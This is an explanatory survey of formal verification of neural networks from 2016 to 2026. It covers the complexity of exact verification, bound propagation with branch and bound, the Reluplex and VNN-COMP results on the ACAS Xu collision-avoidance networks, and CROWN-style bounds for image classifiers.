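# Formal verification of machine learning, 2016 to 2026: what was proved, at what scale, and what was used

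## What it means to prove something about a neural network, and the 2016 agenda

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a precise requirement. Chip designers use it routinely, and programmers have long used it to find bugs in software. Since about 2016, researchers have tried to extend it to machine learning, especially to neural networks. A neural network is a function whose behaviour depends on thousands to billions of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the function fits a collection of examples. Nobody can tell from reading the weights how the network will behave on an input outside that collection, which makes a proof valuable but also hard to obtain.

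### Testing and proof

The usual way to check a neural network is to run it on inputs whose correct answers are known and count the mistakes. In *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) note that this standard practice tests a finite number of inputs, while the inputs that matter may be infinite. Even a finite set can be too large to test in full. If each pixel in a 28 by 28 greyscale picture can keep its shade or move one step lighter or darker, there are up to 3^784 possible pictures, or about 10^374.

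Random sampling gives only limited assurance. If a thousand random trials produce no failure, we can claim with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of such trials would fail. That claim does not cover inputs that someone has deliberately searched for to make the network fail, and people who search usually find one. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the later interest in verification to the discovery by Christian Szegedy and colleagues in 2013 that changes to an image too small for a person to notice could flip the answer of even the most accurate networks. Researchers call the altered inputs adversarial examples. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) reproduces one in which turning a single pixel green in a dashboard-camera picture of a red traffic light changes the network's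 answer to "green light".

A proof does not sample. To know that x² + 1 is positive for every real number x, nobody needs to try values of x; the form of the expression settles it. A trained network is a far longer expression, but it is still an expression, and whoever holds the weights knows every number in it. So one can ask for an argument that covers all inputs of some kind at once. Nearly every result in the field has this general form:

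*For every x in the input set X, the output f(x) lies in the safe set.*

X and the safe set together form the specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the network must do. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network meets a specification, or to find a counterexample, an input in X whose output falls outside the safe set. Many verifiers may also return "unknown".

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a verdict. Neither is much use alone, because a program that always returns "unknown" is sound and one that always returns "proved" is complete.

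Some specifications come from knowledge of the task. For example, engineers can require that a collision-avoidance network never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and closing. They have no such rule to write down for an image classifier. Bollig (2026) notes in *Verification of Neural Networks* that stating mathematically which arrangements of pixels show a dog is enormously difficult, and that anyone who could do it would probably not need the network.

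Researchers therefore settled on a substitute, local robustness. For a given input x with correct label y, it requires the network to assign y to every input x′ within distance ε of x. The distance is often the largest change to any single pixel, so X is a small box around one picture. Singh and colleagues call such properties local and contrast them with global ones, such as the aircraft rule, that are not tied to a particular test input. They regard global properties as the stronger guarantee and local ones as what is available for images and text, where a single pixel carries no clear meaning.

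Local robustness is a limited guarantee because it covers only the neighbourhoods of the chosen inputs. It is also easy to satisfy trivially. Singh and colleagues note that a classifier that gives every input the same label is robust but useless. A figure for proved robustness therefore means little without the classifier's accuracy.

### Why exact answers are expensive

Most of the theory concerns networks in which each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants, and passes each resulting number z through the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU is on (or active) when its input is positive, and passes it through unchanged, and is off when its input is negative, and outputs zero.

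A few tests can give a misleading picture of even a very small network of this kind. Bollig gives one with three ReLUs that computes the larger of two numbers exactly, and a second with the same structure but less tidy weights. The second outputs 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. These inputs all happen to fall where its error is small, so it looks like a slightly noisy copy of the first. For 10 and 0 it outputs about 10.85, and for 1000 and 0 about 1078.

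Proving things about such networks is hard because each ReLU can be on or off. With the on/off pattern fixed, the whole network is a linear function, and checking a linear function against linear limits is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. But n ReLUs have up to 2^n patterns, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 ReLUs.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that the problem is NP-complete, which is the standard reason to doubt that a clever method could avoid going through the patterns. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem. A fast general method for finding solutions would also give a fast method for thousands of other problems, for which researchers have sought one for decades without success. All known methods take exponential time in the worst case.

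Their argument builds a logic puzzle out of ReLUs. The puzzle, known as 3-SAT, asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "A or B or C". Write true as 1 and false as 0. Then the expression

1 − ReLU(1 − (A + B + C))

equals 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is. "Not A" is simply 1 − A. Add up the outputs for all n clauses, and the total reaches n exactly when every clause holds. Whoever can decide whether this network's output ever reaches n can therefore solve the puzzle.

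The published proof had two gaps. Inputs to a network are real numbers, so the construction must force each of them to be (nearly) 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, showed that the component meant to do this let other values through, and replaced it with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. Katz and colleagues had meanwhile fixed that part in their own way. The second gap was in the argument that a proposed solution can be checked quickly. Katz and colleagues took the solution to be an input, but did not rule out inputs that need an enormous number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used the on/off pattern of the ReLUs, which takes one bit per ReLU and leaves a linear program to solve. The hardness therefore comes from the number of ReLUs, and the problem is tractable if that number stays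 below some fixed limit, however large the rest of the network grows. They also showed that the problem is hard even with a single layer and a single output.

Strictly, the NP-complete problem is deciding whether a bad input exists. A safety engineer wants to prove that the property holds for every input, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) classes that problem as coNP-complete. Running the network once confirms a bad input after it has been found, but a proof that there is none may be extremely long.

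Exact verification probably remains hard in the worst case even when a little random noise is added to a network's weights. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) considers noise with a standard deviation of 2^−11, about 0.0005, on every weight. It proves that no sound and complete verifier can be fast on average over the noise for every starting network, unless all NP problems have fast randomised solutions, which few computer scientists believe. The proof uses networks in which the gap between "safe" and "unsafe" grows in proportion to the number of clauses in the underlying puzzle, so the accumulated noise almost never closes it. Soltanalian notes that the theorem does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify. Katz and colleagues had found in experiments that many ReLUs never need a case split, and their method gains its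 speed by putting off the splits as long as possible, as Aws Albarghouthi's textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains.

So the theorems rule out a method that is both exact and always fast, but only experiments can show how large a network a good verifier can handle in practice.

### A proof worked by hand

The main way around the obstacle is to give up exactness first and buy it back where needed. Consider a network with one input, two ReLUs and one output:

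y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), for x between −1 and 1.

Suppose the specification requires y to stay above −0.5. The method that needs the least computation passes the whole range of inputs through the network at once, keeping only a lower and an upper bound at each step. If x lies between −1 and 1, then x + 1 lies between 0 and 2, and so does ReLU(x + 1). ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting ReLU(x) from ReLU(x + 1) gives y a lower bound of 0 − 1 = −1 and an upper bound of 2 − 0 = 2.

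That conclusion is true but does not help: −1 is below −0.5, so the verifier has to return "unknown". No input produces −1, because the first term is 0 only at x = −1 and the second is 1 only at x = 1. Interval arithmetic still includes −1 because it bounds the two terms separately, without accounting for their shared input.

Now cut the input range at x = 0 and repeat the calculation on each half.

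| Inputs | ReLU(x + 1) | ReLU(x) | Interval bound on y | True range of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 2 | 0 to 1 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 1 |

The lower bound is 0 on both halves. Every input is in one half or the other, so y is never below 0. This proves the requirement that y exceed −0.5 for infinitely many inputs, using a few additions and subtractions.

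Computing limits layer by layer in this way is called bound propagation. Branch and bound splits an undecided problem into parts and bounds each one, repeating until every part is settled or a counterexample turns up. Nearly all important verifiers combine the two. Because the limits may be too wide but never too narrow, the method is sound at every stage, and the worst result of stopping early is an "unknown".

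The upper limit in the example shows how many pieces a proof can require. On the right half, the true value of y is exactly 1, but the interval calculation gives an upper limit of 2. Cutting that half into pieces of width w lowers the limit to 1 + w. Proving that y never exceeds 1.5 takes two pieces, proving that it never exceeds 1.01 takes a hundred, and no finite number of pieces proves that it never exceeds 1. If the range of every input is halved, the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so an image with 784 pixels produces 2^784 boxes.

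It is often better to split on whether each ReLU is on or off. On the right half both ReLUs are on, so y = (x + 1) − x = 1, which is exact. Splitting on every undecided ReLU and solving the remaining linear problems gives a complete method, but it can require up to 2^n cases. An improvement that needs less computation keeps each bound as a linear expression in x, which preserves some of the ReLUs' shared dependence on x. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes the resulting choice between complete verifiers, which use branch and bound and take exponential time in the worst case, and incomplete verifiers, which solve a simplified problem in polynomial time but sometimes fail to prove true properties.

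### The 2016 agenda

All of this treats the network as an isolated function. The first broad programme for the field was more ambitious. Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry, all then at Berkeley or Stanford, set it out in a white paper written in July 2016 for a workshop on safety and control at Carnegie Mellon University. The revised text of *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defines the goal as AI systems that are "provably correct with respect to mathematically-specified requirements". A few lines later, it softens this to strong, "ideally provable" assurances.

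Seshia and colleagues started from the classical verification problem, which consists of a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to prove. The verifier must show that the system has the property when it operates in that environment. Jeannette Wing's essay *Trustworthy AI* (2020) later used the same framing and stressed that the environment model serves to make explicit the assumptions under which a proof holds. Seshia and colleagues asked how each of the three parts changes when the system learns from data, and they identified five challenges, which they illustrated mostly with self-driving cars.

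Modelling the environment is harder for a car in rush-hour traffic than for a device driver, which has a well-defined interface to the rest of the computer. In traffic, it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter. The traditional approach is to let the environment do anything within broad limits. But if other drivers may do anything, some of them can always cause a crash, so the verifier reports many failures that would never occur. Seshia and colleagues proposed instead to identify assumptions about the surroundings that are sufficient for safety and that the car can monitor as it drives.

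**Writing specifications.** "Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence" (2016) expresses doubt that anyone could write a formal requirement for a module that tells people from other objects. It suggests specifying the behaviour of the whole car instead, for instance that it keeps a minimum distance from every object while moving. Such a requirement doesn't mention any learned component.

**Modelling learned systems.** Ordinary verification starts from a fixed program or circuit. A neural network has thousands of parameters or more, and some systems continue learning after release, so an earlier proof may not apply to the current version. The 2016 agenda called for models of learned components that are simple enough to verify, and for learning methods that explain their predictions.

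**Scalable engines.** Hardware and software verification became widely used because general-purpose logic solvers became good. Verifying AI would require equally powerful engines that could handle probabilities, continuous motion and degrees of success as well as yes-or-no questions. "Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence" said that many of these problems were likely to be undecidable (no algorithm can solve every case), and accepted that practitioners would often have to use methods that are incomplete or even unsound.

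The last challenge, which they thought was perhaps the toughest, was **correct-by-construction design**, which means developing a system and the proof of its correctness together. One approach pairs a learner with a program that searches for violations and returns each one as a new training example. They considered full correctness by construction difficult and perhaps impossible for self-driving cars. As a fallback, they recommended monitoring the system while it runs and handing control to a simpler, verified module when something goes wrong.

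This is the list as of the October 2017 revision. In the first version, the fourth and fifth items were generating training data and scalability, and correct-by-construction design was not on the list. A 2022 revision kept the five headings from 2017.

The 2016 agenda is cautious for a founding document. It expresses hope for proofs about whole systems in the world, but it also counts simulation guided by a formal specification as "formal verification", although simulation can find failures but cannot rule them out. Citing the agenda as a promise of AI that is proved safe therefore misreads it.

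### What the field took up

Attempts to verify neural networks predate the 2016 agenda. Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella published one in 2010. According to Katz and colleagues, the dedicated tools available before 2017 could handle only very small networks, such as those with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Over the following years the tools improved, beginning with Reluplex and its aircraft networks. The motive also changed, because adversarial examples gave researchers a failure worth ruling out and a property they could specify in one line.

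The research that followed was narrower than the Berkeley programme. In 2025 Cordeiro and colleagues counted more than a dozen network verifiers, including Marabou, α,β-CROWN and PyRAT, and noted a yearly competition that had run since 2020. They judged that the field's first priority had been efficient algorithms and tools. That work belongs to the fourth challenge, mostly the part about a single network with frozen weights. The most popular specification, local robustness, is a requirement on the learned component alone, and Seshia and colleagues had suggested doing without such requirements.

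The choice made sense because a network saved in a file and a range for each input define a problem that two groups can work on separately and then compare results. But the first two challenges remained. Cordeiro and colleagues, who build verifiers themselves, list among the open problems that in most cases nobody has a precise mathematical description of the inputs a network will meet in operation, and that the link between a proof about a network and a proof about the larger system around it is still immature. No company appears among the affiliations on their paper, which are seven universities and colleges and one state research body, the French Atomic Energy and Alternative Energies Commission.

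Results reported as "verified" can therefore differ greatly in four respects. The property proved may be a rule that engineers wanted the system to obey, or the stability of some answers under small changes. The systems differ in size, which should be counted where possible in the switches that a verifier has to resolve as well as in weights. The proofs rest on different assumptions about the inputs, the environment, the computer's arithmetic and the verifier's own code. The results also differ in who used them. Kwiatkowska and Zhang recommend verification for safety-critical and security-critical settings because it requires so much computation, so the natural place to look for evidence of use is in decisions that would have gone differently without the proof, such as whether to let an aircraft fly with the network on board.

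## Aircraft collision avoidance: ten properties of 45 small networks

Much of the early reputation of neural network verification came from work on one family of networks, taken from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes too close. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on them in 2017, and the yearly verifier competition still included them in 2026.

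### From a two-gigabyte table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu belongs to ACAS X, a family of systems meant to improve on the collision-avoidance equipment that large airliners carry today. Its designers model an encounter as a series of decisions under uncertainty rather than writing the avoidance rules by hand. A computer then calculates a score for every possible advisory in every situation and stores the scores in a very large table. In flight, the system looks up its situation in the table and issues the advisory with the best score.

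For horizontal manoeuvres there are five advisories: "clear of conflict", which lets the aircraft hold its course, and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second, a strong one by 3. Seven numbers describe the situation:

- ρ, the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), in feet
- θ, the direction in which the intruder lies, relative to the aircraft's own heading, in radians
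- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, in radians
- v_own and v_int, the two speeds, in feet per second
- τ, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, in seconds
- the previous advisory

Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) report in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the full table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Reducing it by a factor of 180 still left 120 million situations with five scores each, or more than two gigabytes. Modern hardware can hold that easily, but certifying a new aircraft computer is slow and expensive, so they wanted a replacement that would run on existing equipment. They put the practical limit at about 120 megabytes. Decision trees of up to 100 megabytes chose a different advisory from the table in more than 6 per cent of situations. A neural network needed only 2.4 megabytes.

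Training a network only to reproduce the scores worked badly. The best and second-best advisories often have nearly the same score, so a small error can swap them. When the table advised a turn, a network trained this way gave the same advisory only 72 to 74 per cent of the time. Julian and colleagues therefore penalised errors more heavily if they made the best advisory look worse or another look better, which raised agreement to between 90 and 94 per cent. In millions of simulated encounters, the network did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency and slightly worse on one. The researchers attribute the improvement to the network's smoothness, which removes jumps that the grid had introduced.

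A single large network took too long to evaluate, so the developers replaced it with 45 smaller ones, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of τ. Each network takes the other five numbers as inputs, has six layers with 300 ReLUs in total, and outputs five scores, the lowest of which determines the advisory. Each has about 13,000 weights, so the full set replaces 600 million numbers with about 600,000.

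The compression also made the system harder to check. An engineer can in principle check every entry in a finite table, but a network also produces scores for all the situations between those entries, which are too many to list. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues considered insufficient for the networks.

### Requirements in feet and radians

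Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties. Property 3 is the rule that a network must not output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and closing:

*If 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, then "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.*

Here the intruder is roughly 460 to 550 metres away, within about 3.4 degrees of dead ahead, and flying in almost exactly the opposite direction. Property 5 requires a particular turn. It applies to the network for τ = 0 and a previous advisory of "clear of conflict":

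*If 250 ≤ ρ ≤ 400, 0.2 ≤ θ ≤ 0.4, −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.005, 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 400 and 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 400, then "strong right" has the lowest score.*

Angles run anticlockwise, so this intruder is close by and approaching from the left. Property 7 is much broader. It covers the network for τ = 100, where the aircraft will stay vertically separated for a long time, and it restricts the five inputs only to their full ranges:

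*If 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760, −π ≤ θ ≤ π, −π ≤ ψ ≤ π, 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 1200 and 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 1200, then neither strong turn has the lowest score.*

### How Reluplex searches

To prove a property, Reluplex looks for an input that breaks it. If the search ends without one, the property holds.

The search builds on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex keeps a value for every variable. These values always satisfy the equations, but some may be out of bounds. Each step moves one out-of-bounds variable back within its bounds, rewriting the equations if necessary so that other variables change to compensate. The algorithm stops when every variable is within its bounds, or when a variable is out of bounds and nothing it depends on can move in a helpful direction. In the second case, there is no solution.

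A ReLU is not linear, so simplex alone cannot handle it. Reluplex gives each ReLU two variables, b for its input and f for its output, and temporarily allows values that violate f = ReLU(b). One example in the 2017 paper is a small network that computes y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The question is whether some x between 0 and 1 gives a y between 0.5 and 1. The linear equations are b₁ = x, b₂ = −x and y = f₁ + f₂.

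| Step | x | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | y | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Raise y, and f₁ with it | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | f₁ is not ReLU(b₁) |
| Raise b₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₁ is not x |
| Raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₂ is not −x |
| Lower b₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

Reluplex found the answer, x = 0.5, without splitting into cases for either ReLU being on or off. An approach that starts from the on/off patterns would have had four cases to consider.

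Repairing one ReLU can break another, and the search could loop forever. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each ReLU and, after the fifth, splits the problem into two cases, one with that ReLU on and one with it off.

Two further techniques keep the number of splits low. As the search goes on, Reluplex derives tighter bounds for the variables. If the input to a ReLU can no longer be negative, that ReLU must be on and needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs determined whether each of the others was on or off. If the bounds for a variable contradict each other, Reluplex identifies which split caused the contradiction and can undo several splits at once.

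Reluplex answered all eight simple test queries, the slowest in 93 seconds. Among general-purpose solvers, with a limit of four hours per query, the logic solvers CVC4 and Z3 answered none, Yices and MathSat answered two each, and the commercial optimiser Gurobi answered three.

### Ten days of computing

The ten properties were harder. Each applies to between one and 45 networks, which makes 171 separate problems.

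| Property | Requirement | Proved | Refuted | Unfinished | Time for finished runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1500 | 41 | 0 | 4 | 110 hours |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23 hours |
| 3 | Intruder ahead and closing: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | 0 | 0 | 8 hours |
| 4 | Intruder ahead, flying away more slowly: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 hours |
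| 5 | Near intruder approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 hours |
| 6 | Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 hours |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 hours |
| 9 | Nearby intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 28 hours |
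| 10 | Far-away intruder: "clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 hours |

Reluplex proved 130 of the 171, refuted 36 and ran out of time on five. The finished runs add up to about ten days.

The two refuted properties failed for different reasons. For property 8, Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the table. Simulations had already suggested this discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues said that retraining would correct it. For property 2, they concluded that the requirement was at fault. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advisory, so after a turn they may rate "clear of conflict" worst even if the intruder is far away, and the researchers judged this acceptable. Property 2 accounted for 35 of the 36 refutations, which shows that experts can get a specification wrong even for a system they know well.

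They also proved local robustness around a few arbitrary inputs. For one input, no change of up to 0.1 altered the advisory, but for another, a change of at most 0.05 was enough.

### From days to seconds

In 2018 Shiqi Wang and colleagues at Columbia University published ReluVal, which replaces Reluplex's linear-program solver with bound propagation and splits the input ranges where necessary. They reported that it was 200 times faster than Reluplex on average. In 2019 the Reluplex team published a successor, Marabou, with its own simplex engine, better bounds across whole layers, and an option to split a problem into parts and solve them in parallel. Marabou also handles piecewise-linear functions other than ReLU.

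The Marabou experiments checked properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, and the competition adopted the same set. Adding the six single-network properties gives 186 problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that each tool had 116 seconds per problem, so that the whole set would fit into six hours. Three tools, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, settled all 186 problems, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with an AI coding tool.

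Ladner and colleagues list the running times by number but don't say which property each number stands for. The pattern of verdicts fits the order of the 2017 properties and networks. If the numbers follow that order, PyRAT proved property 1 for every network in 1.1 to 2.8 seconds each. Reluplex averaged 2.7 hours for each of the 41 networks it finished. Some of the speedup comes from hardware, since the 2026 tools had graphics processors, but hardware alone can't explain a factor of several thousand.

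The same reading shows that property 7, which Reluplex could not finish checking, is false. In 0.37 seconds, α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in which the network orders a strong turn although the aircraft are well separated vertically. One of Reluplex's verdicts on property 2 also appears to have changed. Reluplex reported counterexamples on 35 of the 36 networks it tested, whereas the 2026 tools found them on 34 and proved the property for the other two. Rounding may be the cause, since Katz and colleagues had warned that their arithmetic did not guarantee soundness.

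The benchmark is now easy. Ladner and colleagues included an intentionally minimal tool, SuperSimple, which searches for a counterexample, then tries bound propagation, and stops if neither works. It settled 92 of the 186 problems without splitting any of them.

The ACAS Xu networks suited verification unusually well, partly because they have few ReLUs. They also have only five inputs, so halving every range produces 32 boxes, far fewer than for an image. PyRAT takes advantage of this by splitting the input ranges of small networks, and splits on ReLUs in larger ones. The inputs are physical quantities, so an aviation engineer can say what should happen at 1,500 feet. The networks were meant to replace a table that was too large for existing aircraft computers, and that table provided a complete, trusted description of what they should output, which few other networks have. When Reluplex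 found its counterexample to property 8, the researchers could compare it with the table and see that the network was wrong.

### Single advisories and whole encounters

All ten properties concern one decision at one moment, and some cover very little of a network's input range. Property 3 covers about one part in 40 million, if we multiply the shares it covers of the five inputs' ranges. Only property 7 covers a network's full input range, and it turned out to be false.

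Property 3 also covers only aircraft that will meet in less than a second, because they are at most 1,800 feet apart and approaching each other at 1,940 feet per second or more. A strong turn changes the heading by less than 3 degrees in that time, so even the right advisory comes too late if the aircraft are at the same altitude. The proof rules out an absurd output, but whether the aircraft avoids a collision depends on the advisories it received during the preceding minute. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to show that following the networks' advice keeps aircraft apart.

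That requires a closed-loop analysis, which follows the network and the aircraft together over time. Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, who had both worked on the compression and on Reluplex, carried one out in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019). They used Reluplex and ReluVal to bound what a network could output across regions of the input space, then computed every way an encounter could unfold under those advisories. If none ends in a collision, the system is safe under the assumed aircraft dynamics. They proved this for networks giving horizontal advisories and for networks giving vertical ones. However, the networks came from simplified systems inspired by ACAS X, and when they allowed the aircraft to move less predictably, they found potentially unsafe encounters. They could restore the guarantee by modifying the controller, for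 example by reducing the penalty for issuing an alert.

In 2022, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran showed in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* that the original 45 networks can let aircraft collide. They worked backwards from collisions to find which earlier situations could lead to them if the aircraft followed the networks' advice. To make this manageable, they rounded the situation to a grid before passing it to the network, and refined the grid whenever the proof failed. Eventually they found encounters in which the original networks let the aircraft collide even without rounding.

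The analysis assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows each advisory instantly and exactly, and an intruder that flies in a straight line. Even under these conditions, which are more favourable than real flight, the networks that satisfied most of the 2017 properties could steer an aircraft into a collision. This does not contradict the earlier proofs, because none of the ten properties requires the aircraft to stay apart.

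### Whether the networks flew

The public evidence suggests that ACAS Xu continued to use its tables rather than neural networks. Descriptions of the neural version sometimes mention a successful 2014 flight test of ACAS Xu on NASA's unmanned aircraft Ikhana, but the first paper on compressing the tables with neural networks dates from 2016. Julian and colleagues evaluated their networks in simulation, and Katz and colleagues called the 45 networks an "early prototype" and a potential replacement for the table.

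The standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE published performance standards for ACAS Xu in 2020. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) still describes the system's decision logic as a set of large lookup tables, with several gigabytes for the horizontal manoeuvres alone, and mentions neural networks as a compression method that earlier research explored. The paper gives no sign that the networks entered the standard or that a proof about them influenced a decision to let an aircraft fly. This evidence is indirect and does not rule out an experimental flight with the networks on board.

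Research on the memory problem that led to the networks has outlasted research on the networks themselves. The 2026 paper describes the size of the tables as a serious obstacle to putting ACAS Xu on unmanned aircraft, and proposes shrinking them with binary decision diagrams, which store a large set of yes-or-no decisions compactly by merging repeated parts.

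## Image classifiers trained so that their robustness can be proved

Image classifiers have far more inputs than the aircraft networks, which have five. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072. Researchers usually try to prove that a classifier is locally robust around one test picture at a time. With this many inputs, they needed bounds that were tighter than intervals but still quick to compute, and a way to train networks so that these bounds could prove robustness.

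### Lines instead of intervals

For the small network y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic bounds the two terms separately and gives limits of −1 and 2 for y. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which bounds each term by a linear function of x so that the shared dependence on x can cancel.

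Suppose the input z to a ReLU lies between l and u. If l is negative and u is positive, the ReLU may be on or off. Researchers call such a ReLU unstable, and CROWN encloses it between two lines:

az ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any slope a between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the range. In the example, x + 1 lies between 0 and 2, so the first ReLU is always on. The second has l = −1 and u = 1, so its output is at most (x + 1)/2. Subtracting gives

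y ≥ (x + 1) − (x + 1)/2 = (x + 1)/2,

which is never negative. Interval arithmetic had to cut the input range in two to prove this, whereas CROWN needs one pass and no cut.

The upper limit on y depends on the slope a of the lower line. CROWN sets a = 1 if u ≥ |l| and a = 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. Here a = 1, so ReLU(x) ≥ x and y ≤ (x + 1) − x = 1. This is the exact maximum, which interval arithmetic could not reach with any finite number of pieces.

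In a larger network, CROWN works backwards from the output, which for a robustness proof is the score of the correct label minus the score of another label. It replaces each ReLU by its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the weight that follows, then substitutes the previous layer, and repeats this until only the inputs remain. The result is a linear function a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + c that never exceeds the difference in scores. The minimum of this function over all pictures within ε of a given one is its value at the given picture minus ε(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|). If the minimum is positive for every wrong label, the network is robust around that picture.

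Zhang and colleagues could compute bounds for a network with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. Their method also works for smooth alternatives to the ReLU. But the proved distances were small. For a seven-layer classifier of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes, they could guarantee on average only that changing each pixel by up to 0.0017 would not turn the answer into one randomly chosen wrong label. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is less than half the smallest step an ordinary image file can store.

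*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways in which later versions tightened the bounds. The first is to optimise the slopes. In the example, a slope of a gives an upper limit of 2 − a, so a = 1 is best. In a deep network, the best slope for one ReLU depends on all the other slopes, so the verifier adjusts them together in small steps to tighten the bound. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a true bound, so the verifier can stop at any point without losing soundness.

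The second concerns branch and bound. Suppose the verifier splits on the second ReLU in the example. In the case where that ReLU is off, y = x + 1. This case covers only x ≤ 0, so the true maximum is 1, but plain CROWN still considers every x up to 1 and returns 2. Here the verifier could simply shorten the range of x. Deeper in a network, however, the condition applies to a weighted sum of many neurons and does not correspond to a range for any single input. Wang and colleagues therefore add the condition to the bound, with a multiplier β that must not be negative:

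y ≤ x + 1 − βx.

When x ≤ 0, the extra term −βx never lowers the right-hand side, so the inequality holds for every permitted β. With β = 1, the right-hand side equals 1, the exact maximum. The verifier searches for good multipliers the same way it searches for good slopes.

Earlier verifiers passed these conditions to linear-program solvers, which graphics processors cannot speed up. Replacing the solvers made branch and bound up to a thousand times faster on a common set of CIFAR-10 problems. The resulting verifier, α,β-CROWN, produced the 2026 figures below.

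### The convex relaxation barrier

These bounds can become only so tight without splitting. The smallest convex region that contains the graph of an unstable ReLU is a triangle. Its top edge is CROWN's upper line, and its lower edges are the two halves of the ReLU. CROWN uses only one lower line for each ReLU, but a linear program can use the whole triangle for all of them at once. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved that no method that relaxes each layer separately can give tighter bounds than the best solution to that program, a limit they called the convex relaxation barrier. The result covers interval arithmetic, CROWN and most other fast verifiers of the time.

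They then measured how much the barrier matters by computing the best possible bounds of this kind, which required solving a linear program for every neuron. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. One network, trained on adversarial examples to classify handwritten digits, had two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. For changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, an attack made it fail on 15.9 per cent of the test pictures. An exact solver proved that the true failure rate was at most 34.4 per cent. The best relaxation could prove only a limit of 61.6 per cent, and a quicker approximation gave 71.3 per cent.

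The same experiment found a much smaller gap on a network of equal size that had been trained using a relaxation of this kind to compute the worst case. The exact failure rate was 14.5 per cent, and the best relaxation gave 17.2 per cent. So the barrier can be severe or minor, depending on how the network was trained. Salman and colleagues concluded that it need not prevent the training of networks with low proved error.

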